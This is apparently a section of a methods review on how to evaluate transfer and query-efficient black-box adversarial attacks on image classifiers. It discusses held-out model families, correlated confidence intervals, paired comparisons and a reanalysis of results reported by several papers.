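Researchers can estimate transfer to an unfamiliar model more fairly by holding out entire families. The 352 models that Arakelyan and colleagues trained came from 21 backbone families, or about 17 models per family. If an experimenter held out one model at random, about 16 others with the same backbone would remain available as surrogates, so the test would measure transfer within a family. Holding out one family at a time avoids this, but it provides only 21 separate tests instead of 352.

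How different the unseen models should be depends on the claim. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists three levels of transfer, from easy to hard: between copies of one architecture trained on different data, between architectures trained for the same task, and between networks for different tasks. A success rate measured at one level shouldn't be used as the success rate for another. The held-out inputs should also match the claim. If researchers claim that an attack works on new classes, they need to hold out whole classes, not just individual images.

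### Intervals when inputs and models repeat

If an attack succeeds on 60% of 500 independently chosen inputs, the usual 95% interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{500}}\approx0.043,$$

or about 4 points either way. Trying the same inputs on four targets gives 2,000 results, but they aren't 2,000 independent observations. If the results of any two models on the same input have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ inputs and $k$ models are worth about

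$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With $\rho=0.5$, the 2,000 results are worth 800. The interval is then 3.4 points either way, compared with 2.1 if a researcher wrongly treats every result as independent. With $\rho=1$, the three extra models add no information about the inputs.

In an extreme case, Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 experiment produced a million results from 100 images by testing 100 perturbations of each image on 100 target models. If the results were independent, the mean success rate of 36% would have a confidence interval of about ±0.1 percentage points. But the images' average success rates had a standard deviation of roughly 0.41, so with 100 images the interval is about ±8 points, and making more perturbations of those images would hardly narrow it.

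These intervals apply only to the models tested. A claim about similar models in general has to treat the models as a sample too. MCG's unadapted first-query success rates on the four ImageNet targets ranged from 26.4% to 70.0%. If the four targets were random draws from a larger group of classifiers, the 95% interval for the group's mean would run from about 22% to 80%. Even this wide interval is only a rough guide, because researchers usually choose models by hand. The only way to narrow the interval is to test more models, preferably from more families.

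Resampling is a practical way to calculate a confidence interval for the success rate when the same inputs and models appear in many results. The researcher draws inputs at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each input together, does the same for model families, and recomputes the rate. The spread of the rate over several thousand repetitions gives the interval.

### Comparing two attacks on the same inputs

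Comparing two attacks takes fewer inputs than estimating either success rate precisely, as long as researchers run both attacks on the same inputs and record which ones each attack succeeds on. Suppose an old attack succeeds on 300 of 500 inputs and a new one on 315. If researchers had tested the attacks on separate sets of 500 inputs, the gain of 3 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way.

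When two attacks are tested on the same inputs, only the inputs on which one succeeds and the other fails matter to the comparison. If only the new attack succeeded on 20 inputs and only the old one on 5, the interval is 1.9 points either way. If neither attack were better, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.004. But the same totals could come from 120 inputs on which only the new attack succeeded and 105 on which only the old one did. The interval would then be 5.9 points either way, and the probability about 0.35. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two totals, so papers should publish the result for every input.

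The published gains of MCG illustrate the problem. Yin and colleagues write that they used "500 images of each class" for ten classes from the ImageNet validation set. That set has only 50 images per class, so they probably used 500 in total.

They probably attacked even fewer images, because most of their success rates for ResNet-18 are close to whole numbers of successes out of 321, and most of those for VGG-16 fit 345. These could be the numbers of images that each target classified correctly. The difference is surprising, because Yin and colleagues report a lower error rate on the full validation set for ResNet-18 (28.41%) than for VGG-16 (30.24%). Feng and colleagues report the same two rates with the networks swapped, which fits the counts better.

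| Target | Fixed surrogate | Surrogate fitted to past answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 186 of 321 (57.9%) | 193 of 321 (60.1%) | 7 images |
| VGG-16 | 243 of 345 (70.4%) | 246 of 345 (71.3%) | 3 images |

For VGG-16, the gain could easily be due to chance. Even if three images changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.25. For ResNet-18, the probability is below 0.05 only if at most one image changed from success to failure. If two did, and nine changed the other way, it would be 0.065. Fitting the surrogate raised first-query success on all four ImageNet targets, which is encouraging, but the four results aren't independent if the images overlap.

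### When the order of inputs matters

MCG learns from the target model's earlier responses, so its result on one input can depend on which inputs came before. This makes an average of its results harder to interpret.

The average first-query success rate depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the rate starts at 50%, rises steadily to 60% over the first 200 inputs and then stays there. The average is 55% after 200 inputs and 59% after 1,000. Neither average equals the attack's success rate at the start or after it has finished learning.

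A trend can also come from the inputs themselves. If the images are sorted by class and the classes that are easy to attack come last, the success rate will rise even if the attacker learns nothing. An attacker that has recently worked on many images of dogs might also do better on the next dog than on the first truck.

Researchers should run the whole attack several times, shuffling the inputs each time, and plot success against position. They should also run the attack with a fixed surrogate in each order. At any position, the difference between the two versions comes from the stored answers, apart from random variation in the attack. Yin and colleagues compared fixed and fitted surrogates but published only averages, so we can't tell whether the small gain was still growing at the end.

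A single run is too noisy for such a plot. In a block of 50 inputs with a success rate of 50%, the interval is about 14 points either way. Averaging over 20 shuffled runs would reduce it to around 3 points.

The usual confidence intervals need care because the results within a run affect each other. Resampling individual inputs after a run ignores that dependence, so it is safer to treat each shuffled run as one observation. The researchers would have to repeat the runs with new images to show how much the result depends on the choice of images.

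A target is no longer fully unseen once the attacker has queried it on other images, even if the attacker has never seen its gradients. The attacker should therefore start attacking each held-out model with no stored answers, and the report should give the success rate both at the start and after a stated number of earlier inputs.

### Two sets of results for CG-Attack

Feng and colleagues reported that CG-Attack needed 81.6 queries on average against ResNet-Preact-110 on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues later reported 230.0 for the same attack and architecture. Both reported a 100% success rate, so failed attacks can't explain the difference.

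The two papers' experiments differed in at least two ways. Feng and colleagues trained the flow on three surrogates, while Yin and colleagues used one, a ResNet-18. The target was also a different checkpoint (a separately trained set of weights). It misclassified 10.04% of test images in the earlier paper and 6.29% in the later one.

Other attacks can help separate these causes, because the choice of surrogates can affect MetaAttack but not SignHunter. Each cell below gives the mean number of queries in Feng et al., then in Yin et al.

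| Target | SignHunter | MetaAttack | CG-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 135, 167 | 363, 643 | 82, 230 |
| DenseNet | 214, 197 | 412, 759 | 43, 223 |
| VGG | 244, 238 | 392, 686 | 56, 386 |
| PyramidNet | 162, 128 | 320, 602 | 30, 94 |

SignHunter's means rose or fell by no more than about a quarter, so the new targets were probably not much harder. MetaAttack's means nearly doubled, and CG-Attack's grew by factors of 2.8 to 6.9. The weaker set of surrogates is therefore the most likely cause, though the two groups may also have used different settings. Four runs of CG-Attack, testing each set of surrogates against each checkpoint on the same images, would settle the question.

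This may also explain why Yin and colleagues published two different sets of query counts for MCG combined with CG-Attack on CIFAR-10. In the comparison with the lower counts, all 24 TREMBA figures match Feng and colleagues' results exactly, although Yin and colleagues say they retrained competing methods with their own surrogate. The lower counts may therefore come from Feng and colleagues' setup. In the targeted half of that comparison, however, the MCG figures match Yin and colleagues' main results, so that half probably compares attacks on different targets.

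The choice of images may matter as much as the choice of surrogates. Both groups used SignHunter to attack a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with weights from the same software library and the same perturbation budget, but each group chose its own ten classes at random. The attack succeeded on every image in both papers, but it took a mean of 278.2 queries in the earlier paper and 60.2 in the later one. If the weights and settings were the same, the images alone changed the mean by a factor of more than four.

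### Small samples on a commercial service

Both groups also tested CG-Attack on Imagga, a commercial image-labeling service. An attack succeeded if it removed the three highest-scoring labels within 500 queries. Feng and colleagues reported 85% success on 20 images, and Yin and colleagues reported 74% on 100 images.

The apparent drop of 11 percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference. A 95% interval suited to small samples runs from 64% to 95% for the earlier rate and from 65% to 82% for the later one. In the test with 20 images, each image changed the rate by 5 points.

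Some other differences are probably too large to be sampling error. Plain NES averaged 373 queries in the earlier test and 35 in the later one, with success rates of 30% and 44%. The groups may have used different settings, or the service may have changed its model between the tests. Anyone testing a commercial service should therefore report the date and run all the attacks on the same images over the same period.

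In the later test, some gains are large enough to judge from the totals alone. MCG raised SignHunter's success from 51 to 82 of the 100 images. Even in the least favourable case, 49 images would have changed from failure to success and 18 from success to failure, which would be very unlikely by chance. CG-Attack's rise from 74 to 81 is less certain, because the seven extra successes could be the net result of many changes in both directions.

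### Can an attacker predict success on a single input?

Katzir and Elovici argue that it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a given perturbation will fool a given black-box target. They have in mind attackers for whom failure would have severe consequences, such as a spy who must pass an airport's face recognition system. They say that even an 80% chance of success would not be enough for them.

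Perfect transfer was rare in their experiments. On the digit networks, no source image had an average targeted success rate above 60%, and very few had an untargeted rate of 80% or more.

They also tested whether the choice of surrogate matters by training two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. They used identical attack settings on both and tried the resulting perturbations on 100 other copies. The outcome was the same for both surrogates in 80% of untargeted cases, but agreement fell to 27% when they left out the cases that failed with both. They concluded that an attacker can't use a surrogate to predict transfer.

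The lower figure makes prediction look harder than it is, because leaving out joint failures removes only cases of agreement and so must lower the figure. Suppose that out of 100 trials, 73 fail with both surrogates, 7 succeed with both and 20 succeed with only one, split evenly between the two. Agreement is 80% overall and 26% without the joint failures, close to the published figures. Each surrogate succeeds in 17 of the 100 trials. When a perturbation from one surrogate succeeds, the matching one from the other also succeeds in 7 of 17 cases, or 41%, which is more than twice the overall success rate of 17%.

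This experiment also compares two perturbations, one from each surrogate. An attacker would be more likely to make one perturbation and test it on another model before using it. Katzir and Elovici assume the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and training method, so the attacker could train extra copies to test on.

Their own figures show how well that would work. Let $p$ be the share of copies that a perturbation fools. If a perturbation has fooled one random copy, the chance that it also fools another is

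$$\frac{\mathbb E[p^2]}{\mathbb E[p]}=\frac{\operatorname{sd}(p)^2+m^2}{m}.$$

For VGG-19, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45, one successful test on a spare copy would raise the expected success rate from 36% to about 92%. On the digit networks, it would rise from 8% to about 49%. The claim that prediction is practically impossible is too strong for an attacker who can make such copies and accept some risk of failure, though it may hold for one who needs certainty.

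It may also have been unusually hard to predict whether the perturbations in these experiments would transfer. HopSkipJump stays close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a small shift in the target's boundary can decide whether the attack works. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements suggest that perturbations that go well past the boundary transfer more often.

Prediction is much harder when the target belongs to an unfamiliar model family. For random forests, the low correlation (0.24) between success on the digit networks and success on the forests is a greater obstacle than the larger spread of success rates. Katzir and Elovici interpret that spread as a sign that transfer to forests is harder to predict, but spread between perturbations makes prediction possible, as long as the attacker can find out which perturbations do well.

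The mean squared error of a predicted probability makes the two situations comparable. For the VGG-19 copies, predicting 36% for every perturbation gives an error of 0.23. An attacker who knew each perturbation's average success on such copies could reduce the error to about 0.03. For the random forests, predicting 74% every time gives an error of 0.192, and the best linear prediction from success on the digit networks reduces it only to about 0.185.
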